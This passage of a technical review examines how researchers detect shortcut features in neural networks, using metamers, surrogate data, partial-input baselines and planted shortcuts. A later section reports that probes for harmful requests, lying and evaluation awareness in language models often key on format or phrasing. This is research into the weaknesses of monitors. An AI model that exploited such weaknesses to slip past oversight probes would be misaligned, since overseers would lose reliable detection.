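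Lukas and colleagues take the improvement as evidence that matching several networks brings out the features the task requires. A simpler explanation is that matching more networks leaves less of the input free to vary. With linear layers, a change to the input that preserves the matched activations must lie in the null space of every network in the group, and adding a network can shrink that set but not enlarge it. Comparing the group with a single network that imposes the same number of independent constraints could separate the two explanations. Lukas and colleagues also call the convolutional metamers more "human-like", but they based this on other networks' answers and automatic measures of image quality, without testing people.

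In *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models*, Ono, Yamashita and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to 80 networks in 15 families, but matched predicted brain responses instead of activations in the networks' own layers. For each network, they fitted linear models that predict activity in two visual areas of eight people's brains. They then made 9,000 images, each matching the predictions of every network in one family.

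On the error scale, 0 means identical predictions and 1 is the typical difference between two unrelated photographs. The average error was 0.09 within the family an image was made for and 0.41 in other families, so a good part of what one family ignores affects the others' predictions.

Transfer between two families also depended on direction. Metamers made for the VGG family preserved other families' predictions relatively well, but other families' metamers didn't preserve VGG's. For the MobileNet family, the pattern was reversed. This can happen even with linear layers. All of one layer's metamers work for a second layer only if the second ignores everything the first ignores, and even then the second layer's metamers may fail for the first. The number of constraints may also contribute, since there were eight VGG networks and only three MobileNets, a problem Ono and colleagues acknowledge.

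### Graphs

Xu and colleagues made metamers for networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations. They kept the links fixed and replaced each node's description. For one standard network on a citation dataset, the new descriptions had a cosine similarity of only 0.11 to the originals, but 96% of the papers kept their predicted label. Widening the hidden layer reduced this invariance, which is consistent with the formula $d - r$.

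When Xu and colleagues changed the links instead, the program found only graphs almost identical to the original, and even then about a fifth of the labels changed. They conclude that such metamers don't exist for these networks. But links are either present or absent, so the program had to use approximate gradients and may have missed some metamers.

They also report that metamers of one network can severely disrupt another. They tested this by retraining each network on the metamers and measuring its accuracy on the original data. The lowest accuracy was 71%, compared with 76% to 78% after training on the original descriptions, so the disruption was modest. Retraining also tests what a network can learn from the metamers, so it doesn't show whether a network trained on real data would recognise them.

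### Looking for the largest ignored change

A metamer program stops once the responses match, however much the image has changed. In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) instead pick one output unit, such as the one for "cup", and search for images that keep its response high but differ as much as possible from a reference image at some earlier stage of the network. An evolutionary search proposes 50 images at a time and builds the next set from the best 30%. It needs only the network's responses, not its gradients, so it could also work on living neurons.

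When the search maximised the difference in pixels, it mostly changed brightness and contrast. When it maximised the difference in a middle layer, it changed texture and colour, and in a late layer, it changed the viewpoint or the number of objects. The images were further from the reference than two photographs of the same class usually are from each other.

The larger changes weren't always easier to recognise. The table shows how often other networks with standard training chose the right class out of twelve for images made from two versions of ResNet-50.

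| Version and layer | Metamers | Largest-change images |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training, middle layer | 94% | 48% |
| Standard training, late layer | 31% | 78% |
| Adversarial training, middle layer | 99.7% | 72% |
| Adversarial training, late layer | 99.4% | 72% |

The largest-change images were easier to recognise only for the late layer of the standard network. Differences between the two methods also make this comparison hard to interpret. A metamer has to match a whole layer, but Tausani and colleagues only loosely preserve the response of a single unit. They also build every image with a generator trained on natural pictures, which keeps out the noise that makes many metamers unrecognisable.

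The 31% figure is also doubtful. In the standard network's late layer, the metamers were on average 357 units from the photographs they were supposed to match, while two photographs of the same class are 385 units apart. For the adversarially trained network, the corresponding distances were 8 and 239. The program apparently failed to match the standard network's responses, which could by itself make those metamers hard to recognise.

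### From invariance to reliance

A metamer shows that a model doesn't respond to a particular combination of changes, but the model might still respond to each change on its own. In the three-pixel example, every pixel changed, even though the layer responds to all of them. Similarly, the triple classifier in the coin example relies on both $x_3$ and $x_4$, but flipping both leaves the product unchanged and so produces a metamer.

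The result also holds only for one input. A ReLU unit that computes $\max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ gives zero for both (0.2, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.1), and small changes to either pixel near those inputs don't affect its output. At (0.9, 0.8) its output is 0.7, and changing either pixel changes it. The model's answer also needn't depend on every detail preserved in a metamer, because later layers may discard some of them.

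An invariance may never matter for real data. Suppose $x_1 - x_2 + x_3$ is close to 0.1 in every real input to the three-pixel layer. The metamer with 0.7 would then never occur in practice, and the layer could ignore the difference without harm. Similarly, a unit that responds to cats' ears might also respond to some noise patterns. Its metamers could be unrecognisable even though the network relies on ears in every photograph of a cat. Feather and colleagues point out that networks often agree with people on natural images and sounds but behave very differently from them on other inputs.

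The starting image strongly affects what a metamer looks like. If the program starts from the reference photograph, the loss is already zero, and people will recognise the result. If it starts from a photograph of another class, a small change can sometimes match the reference's responses, and people will still see the other class. So when a metamer is unrecognisable, it is partly because the program started from noise.

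The results also depend on the search method. When Feather and colleagues added a penalty for rough images, people recognised a standard AlexNet's metamers more often, though still less often than those of adversarially trained networks. The search may not sample all possible metamers evenly. The unrecognisable ones it found still exist, but uneven sampling could distort comparisons between networks.

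A high recognition rate doesn't prove that a model has human-like vision either. A model that copies its input discards no information, so its metamers are identical to the original images and people recognise all of them.

Researchers can't make metamers for people in the same way, because they can't measure every response in a person's brain. Kamao and colleagues get closer by changing a photograph along directions taken from a network's features. After each answer, their program adjusts the size of the change to find the smallest one the participant notices. People were less sensitive to changes based on the network's early features than to those based on later ones.

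To find out whether an invariance affects decisions on real data, researchers would have to use real inputs. They could look for pairs of photographs that differ mostly in directions that a layer discards, and check whether the two should have different labels. If pairs that should have different labels are common, the network is discarding information that it needs.

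## Can surrogate data reveal a shortcut?

Surrogate data work well for testing a suspected shortcut, but much less well for finding an unknown one. To test a suspected cue, researchers make one set of inputs that keeps the cue and randomises everything else, and another that does the reverse. To search for an unknown shortcut, they can test a model on a series of surrogates that keep more and more of the real data. A high score is suspicious if the surrogates don't yet contain anything the model ought to be using.

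### Testing a suspected cue

The two tests have four possible outcomes. The examples in the table are classifiers for the six-coordinate coin data described earlier, where the pair $x_1x_2$ and the triple $x_3x_4x_5$ each determine the label.

| | Accuracy falls without the cue | Accuracy holds without the cue |
|---|---|---|
| High accuracy with only the cue | The model relies on the cue. Example: the pair classifier, tested for the pair | The model can use the cue but doesn't need it. Example: the classifier that uses the triple and falls back on the pair, tested for the pair |
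| Chance accuracy with only the cue | The model uses the cue in combination with something else, or removing it damaged the input in another way. Example: the triple classifier, tested for $x_3$ | No sign of reliance. Example: the triple classifier, tested for the pair |

Either test can mislead on its own. If we ran only the test that keeps $x_3$, we would wrongly conclude that the triple classifier doesn't need $x_3$. If we ran only the test that removes the pair, we would miss that the fallback classifier has learned the pair.

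The result also depends on what replaces the rest of the input. The fallback classifier switches to the pair only when the triple's coordinates are not exactly +1 or −1. If we replace them with fresh coin tosses of +1 or −1, it keeps using the triple and scores 50% on data that keep only the pair. This puts it in the bottom right cell instead of the top right one, so it's worth randomising the rest of the input in more than one way.

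### Planted shortcuts

Researchers can check such tests by planting a shortcut themselves. Duboudin, Dellandréa and colleagues (2023), in *Look Beyond Bias with Entropic Adversarial Data Augmentation*, planted three shortcuts that held for every training image. They gave all MNIST digits of a class the same colour. They put a 5 × 5 pixel patch in the corner of every CIFAR-10 photograph, with a different colour for each class. In a second version of CIFAR-10, the patch was always red and its position depended on the class.

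For the test, they gave every image the average of the training colours or patches. This made the shortcut useless and left the rest of the picture unchanged. The table shows a ResNet18's accuracy.

| Shortcut | With the shortcut | Shortcut neutralised | Same network trained and tested without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of the digit | 100% | 18.8% | 99.4% |
| Colour of the patch | 100% | 10.3% | 77.4% |
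| Position of the patch | 100% | 10.0% | 77.4% |

The removal test exposed all three shortcuts. In the last case, all three training runs scored exactly 10.0%, so the networks probably gave every image the same label. They may still have learned something about airplanes or horses, because the images still contained an average patch, which may have overridden everything else. Deleting the patch completely would help to settle this.

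Duboudin and colleagues knew what to neutralise, so the three successes don't measure how often a search would find an unknown shortcut. They also tried to remove the shortcut without telling the program what it was. One network learned to classify the images in the usual way. Another learned to redraw them so that a classifier could no longer identify the class, while preserving whatever the first network had not used. A final classifier trained on both the original and the redrawn images scored 97.3%, 78.9% and 75.6% on the neutralised tests. None of the nine other methods they tried exceeded 28%.

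The redrawn images also let a person see what the first network was using. On photographs of people's activities, where the background usually indicates the activity, the gain was much smaller, from 49.1% to 54.4%. Planted shortcuts are probably easier to separate from the rest of a picture than natural ones.

Lei, Zanchettin and colleagues (2024), in *Computational experiments with cellular-automata generated images*, controlled the whole image by generating it with a cellular automaton. The automaton starts with a row of cells in random states and computes each new row by applying a fixed rule to each cell in the row above and its neighbours. The stacked rows form an image. For the second class, they shuffled the pixels of each image, so the classes differed only in how the pixels were arranged.

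They measured a rule's difficulty by the logarithm of the number of neighbourhood patterns it has to cover:

$$S = (1+k)\ln n_s,$$

where $n_s$ is the number of states and $k$ the number of neighbours. A rule with two states and two neighbours covers 8 patterns, which gives $S = 2.1$. With six states and 20 neighbours, $S$ is 37.6. The networks learned simple rules almost perfectly, and their accuracy dropped sharply once $S$ passed a certain level.

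Lei and colleagues then put two rules side by side in each image, one easier than the other and either sufficient to identify the class. When the rules differed greatly in difficulty, the networks did about as well as networks trained on the easier rule alone, even when that rule covered only a fifth of the image. When both were moderately difficult, the networks learned neither as well as they would have learned the easier one alone.

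Similar accuracies don't prove that the networks relied on the easy side of the images. Shuffling only the easy side of the test images would directly test whether the networks rely on it, and shuffling only the hard side would test whether the easy side is enough.

### Giving a model part of the input

Partial-input tests keep one part of each example and delete the rest. Researchers usually train a new model on that part, so the result describes the dataset and not any existing model.

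The best-known case is natural language inference, where a model compares a hypothesis with a premise. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on only the words and word pairs in the hypotheses. It was right 67.0% of the time on SNLI, a standard collection, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. It scored about 53% on the more varied MultiNLI.

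The clues came from how paid workers wrote the sentences. Each worker saw a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. Workers could quickly contradict a premise by saying that someone is sleeping or that nobody is there. They could quickly write something the premise implied by making the premise vaguer, so "animal" and "outdoors" became signs of implication. Both words appear in the example in the workers' instructions. Sentence length was another clue, since half of the hypotheses with 12 or more tokens belonged to the "neither" class.

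Gururangan and colleagues then split the test examples into those their classifier got right and those it got wrong. Three leading models that saw both sentences scored 92% to 93% on the first group and 69% to 73% on the second. The researchers concluded that the models relied heavily on the clues. But the second group might be harder for other reasons, and Srikanth and Rudinger later showed, by editing premises, that a model trained on both sentences does use the premise to a large extent.

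In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran the test on ten datasets. On six, their model clearly beat always guessing the most common label. On one of those six, it scored 86.6%, while the best published result for models that saw both sentences was 80.6%. On the other four datasets, it did no better than guessing the most common label.

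It's tempting to call those four datasets clean. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, showed why that would be a mistake. They planted a code word in each sentence of every SNLI example, and the combination gave away the label:

| Label | Code words (premise + hypothesis) |
|---|---|
| Implied | A+B, C+D, E+F |
| Contradicted | A+F, C+B, E+D |
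| Neither | A+D, C+F, E+B |

Each code word occurs once with every label, so a single code word doesn't help predict the label. A model needs both sentences to use the code, and given both, it can label every example correctly without understanding the text. The partial-input test misses this planted shortcut by design, just as a test of $x_3$ alone misses the triple.

Feng and colleagues also looked for such clues in the unaltered data. A model that saw only the hypothesis was right 70.1% of the time. Adding the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%, which means the second model solved 15% of the examples the first couldn't. In one case, the word "camera" was enough for it to answer correctly that "The young boy is crying" contradicts the premise, presumably because people smile at cameras. Some of the gain may be legitimate, because the noun can be real evidence, as when it is "train"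 and the hypothesis is about a boy playing with toys.

The problem remains when language models replace the paid workers. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that when language models write the hypotheses, classifiers can still predict the labels from the hypotheses alone. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses did much better on those of other language models than on SNLI, so the models' hypotheses seem to contain similar clues.

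Multiple-choice questions have the same weakness, and a small edit can show what the clue was. Balepur and colleagues describe a question about which object best demonstrates a certain kind of chemical reaction. Given only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the car engine, because the other objects belonged in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle as the new odd one out and got the answer wrong. This is a single example, but the mistake is the one expected from a model that picks the odd one out.

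### Sentence templates in language models

Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) planted a shortcut in the grammar of sentences in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*. They further trained OLMo-2 language models on statements that link a subject to a fact about it, such as a place to its country or a book to its author. Each kind of fact had its own template, a fixed sequence of word types such as verb, adverb, verb. They then tested the models with each fact's own template and with a template from another subject area. The table gives the share of correct answers for the largest model, which has 13 billion parameters.

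| Wording of the prompt | Own template | Another area's template |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | 93% | 56% |
| Random words of the same types | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase with a different structure | 84% | 50% |

The models clearly learned a link between wording and subject area, since changing the template cut accuracy by half. It's less clear that they relied on the template alone. When the words were replaced with random ones of the right types, which preserves little besides the template, accuracy was only 13%. The paper's striking example, in which a model answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", is therefore not typical. When the questions were paraphrased, which removes the template, accuracy stayed at 84%. Paraphrasing lowered the smallest model's accuracy from 93% to 53%, so that model depended more on the template, though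 still in combination with suitable words.

The planted link may not count as a shortcut either. Shaib and colleagues deliberately used vague sentences that link the subject to the answer without specifying how. The words alone don't show whether the prompt asks for a country or a genre, but in training the template indicated which. A person who had learned from the same sentences might also make mistakes when the template was switched.

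Shaib and colleagues also tested models trained by others, using existing tasks such as deciding whether a message is positive or negative. With synonyms, OLMo-2-7B was right 85% of the time on "in-domain" templates and 48% on "cross-domain" ones. But they had sorted the templates into these groups by whether the model answered correctly with the exact wording. A template that confuses the model for any reason would count as cross-domain, and a version with synonyms would probably confuse it too. Part of the drop could therefore come from the sorting. The same applies to GPT-4o, whose accuracy fell from 69% to 36%. Shaib and colleagues call the GPT-4o result speculative because nobody outside OpenAI can confirm whether the model trained on these templates.

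### Format and topic in safety probes

Developers want to detect from a language model's internal activations whether a request is harmful, whether the model is lying, or whether it recognises that it is being tested. They usually train a probe on those activations to do this. Many probes are almost perfect on data like their training examples, but the examples with the property of interest often also differ from those without it in format, topic or wording.

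In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) separated a prompt's format from its purpose. Probes of this kind are usually trained to distinguish exam questions from casual user requests. Devbunova added user requests rewritten as exam questions, and casual prompts from a test of dialogue comprehension. The table shows how often a probe on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model classified each kind of prompt as a test.

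| Training data | Exam questions | Casual prompts from a test | Casual user requests | User requests in exam format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions and casual requests | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four kinds | 98.5% | 100% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The first probe responded to layout and not to formal language, since a more academic tone made almost no difference. The results don't establish Devbunova's conclusion that the second probe had learned the real distinction, because this probe had trained on examples of all four kinds and may simply have learned to recognise each source. The casual test prompts were also only the first lines of dialogues, which contain no obvious sign of a test. Prompts from a fifth source would be a better check.

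*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested probes for harmful requests by removing the harm from each request while keeping its structure. For example, a request for instructions to build a weapon became one for instructions to bake bread. The probes had classified at least 98.6% of the original requests correctly, but they recognised only 8% to 37% of the new ones as harmless. Paraphrasing the new requests to remove the original structure raised accuracy to between 83% and 100%. The probes had evidently learned how requests in the harmful collections are phrased.

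They also found that a simple classifier based on counts of words and short phrases often did nearly as well as the probes on familiar data. This shows only that a shortcut was available, and the evidence that the probes used one comes from the rewritten requests.

While the rewrites tested phrasing, *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) tested topic, using pairs of requests on the same subject in a similar form. One request in each pair asked for something harmful and the other for legitimate work, such as analysing a malicious program during an authorised investigation. On the usual mixed data, the chance that the probe scored a randomly chosen harmful request higher than a randomly chosen harmless one was above 99% for all five models tested. On the main set of 70 pairs, it was 70% to 86%.

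Within a pair, however, the harmful request got the higher score 83% to 93% of the time. The probes did detect the difference between the requests, but scores varied too much between pairs for any single threshold to work well. With the thresholds chosen on the original data, the probes caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests but also blocked 69% to 99% of the harmless ones. Training on matched pairs restored the distinction in the three models where Schwarz tried it.

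The two studies got different results on harmless requests that contain alarming words, such as how to "kill" a computer process. Wang and colleagues' probes raised false alarms for 40% to 80% of these requests, whereas Schwarz's probes rarely blocked requests from the same collection. They built their probes differently, so a shortcut in one probe may not be present in another. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) reports that detection on unfamiliar collections improves when the input ends with an instruction to classify it, even if the instruction names no criterion. All the collections consisted of chat-style requests, so the result doesn't show whether the improved probes still depend on format.

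Lie detectors have similar problems. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) presents three test sets in which a suspected cue would mislead a detector that relied on it. In the first, the model is told to put its answer in square brackets. The true answer to a sum appears in round brackets and a false one in square brackets, so a probe that responds to whether the model followed the instruction will mistake the false answer for the true one. In the second, earlier examples reward wrong answers, which makes a false answer more likely than a true one. In the third, the model plays a character who privately believes something false.

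Like grafts, the three tests predict a particular mistake. Each of the eight existing probes failed at least one test, but a new probe passed all three. Its training data included answers that conflict with instructions, so passing the first test is less surprising than passing the other two.

Another 2026 paper, *Position*, asks for stronger evidence in research on misaligned models. It tested deception probes on honest statements that resemble deception, including sarcasm, translations of a deceptive sentence, and lines an actor is rehearsing. The probes often wrongly flagged these statements as deceptive.

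### Features that people can't see

All these tests began with someone noticing a possible cue, but people can't see some cues. Adversarial examples are images with tiny changes that people don't notice but that make a network give the wrong label. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that these changes work because they alter real patterns in the data that predict the class well but that people can't see.

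*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) describes how researchers tested this with two training sets built from adversarial examples. For example, they could change the pixels in a photograph of a cat slightly until a trained network classified it as a dog, then label it "dog". To a person it looks like a mislabelled cat. In one set, they chose the new class at random, so nothing visible in the pictures predicted the label. In the other set, they used a fixed rule, such as labelling every cat as a dog.

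According to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), networks trained on such images still did well on ordinary, correctly labeled test photographs. Under the fixed rule, visible features can't explain this success, because a network that had learned from them would call every ordinary cat a dog.

Training on these images shows that a network can classify images using the invisible features alone. Adversarial changes add such features to an image and switch an ordinary network's answer to the chosen class, which is evidence that ordinary networks use them too. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* adds that some adversarial examples don't involve such features and instead exploit a flaw in one particular network.

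Someone who judges surrogates by eye can miss predictive patterns in an image that seems to contain only an outline. This risk is greatest when a neural network helped to produce the surrogate, as with cue-conflict images.

### Attribution maps and targeted edits

An attribution map rates each part of an input by how much it contributed to the model's answer. If a network relies on the coloured patch planted by Duboudin and colleagues, a good map should highlight the corner of the photograph containing it, so an observer would notice the problem without having suspected the patch beforehand. With their coloured digits, the map would highlight the digit whether the network used its colour or its shape, since both occupy the same pixels. Randomising the colour distinguishes these two cases.

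Maps also work poorly for cues spread over the whole input, such as overall brightness, the grammar of a sentence or the covariance of distant pixels, because every part contributes a little. Surrogates can keep or remove such a cue as a whole, but they don't show which part of an individual image mattered.

The map may also be unreliable. Lei and colleagues used images in which they knew which parts followed a rule. They found that the results of common attribution methods depended strongly on the type of network, and that the methods varied widely in how well they found the regions that mattered to the network.

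Targeted edits change one detail of a real input. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) applies them to models that look for the mistake in a record of an AI agent's work. The researchers move a suspected cue to another place in the same record and leave the mistake where it was, so any change in the answer must come from the cue. The researchers also measure accuracy, because a model can depend on a cue even when its answer doesn't move with it.

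Such edits keep the input realistic and identify the cause more precisely than surrogates do. But someone has to think of the cue and find a way to move it without changing the right answer. Srikanth and Rudinger edited their examples by hand, which limited them to a few hundred. A program can produce thousands of surrogates, and a single set removes every cue of a certain kind, including those nobody has listed. If accuracy falls, researchers can then use edits to find which cue was responsible.

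### Searching without a suspicion

A search for a shortcut starts with surrogates that keep very little of the original data. For images, the first set might match only the pixel averages of each class. Later sets would add covariances, then local texture, then larger pieces of the picture. For text, the series could run from length to word frequencies, word pairs and whole phrases. At each stage, the researcher judges whether the surrogates keep enough information to solve the task legitimately. If they don't and the model still does well, it is probably using a shortcut.

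Surrogate data should reveal whether a network relies on the coloured patch. Every image of a class has the same 25 pixels in the same corner, so surrogates with each pixel drawn independently reproduce the patch exactly. A network that relies on the patch would label these surrogates with nearly perfect accuracy, even though the rest of each image looks like noise. Networks fully trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 images score near or below chance on surrogates of this kind, so the result would stand out.

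Now suppose the patch can appear anywhere in the picture. It has 28 × 28 = 784 possible positions, and any given pixel falls inside it at most 25/784, or about 3%, of the time. The class averages therefore change only slightly, and a Gaussian clone turns the patch into a faint haze. A network that relies on recognising the patch would score near chance on the clone, just as a network that recognises wings and fur would. The researcher would wrongly conclude that the patch-recognising network uses complex and presumably legitimate structure.

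Surrogates that preserve local texture might keep the movable patch, which would raise the score. But they would also keep fur and feathers, so a high score would no longer suggest a shortcut. A search can therefore miss a shortcut if the matched statistics don't capture it, or if they capture it only together with cues that the model is supposed to use.

The movable patch would be easier to find by testing the model on photographs from a source that doesn't add it. *Auditing Failure Attribution* mentions the equivalent for text, testing a model on examples by writers whose work was not in the training data. If accuracy drops, the researcher still has to find out why, but has a reason to look for a shortcut that no surrogate revealed.
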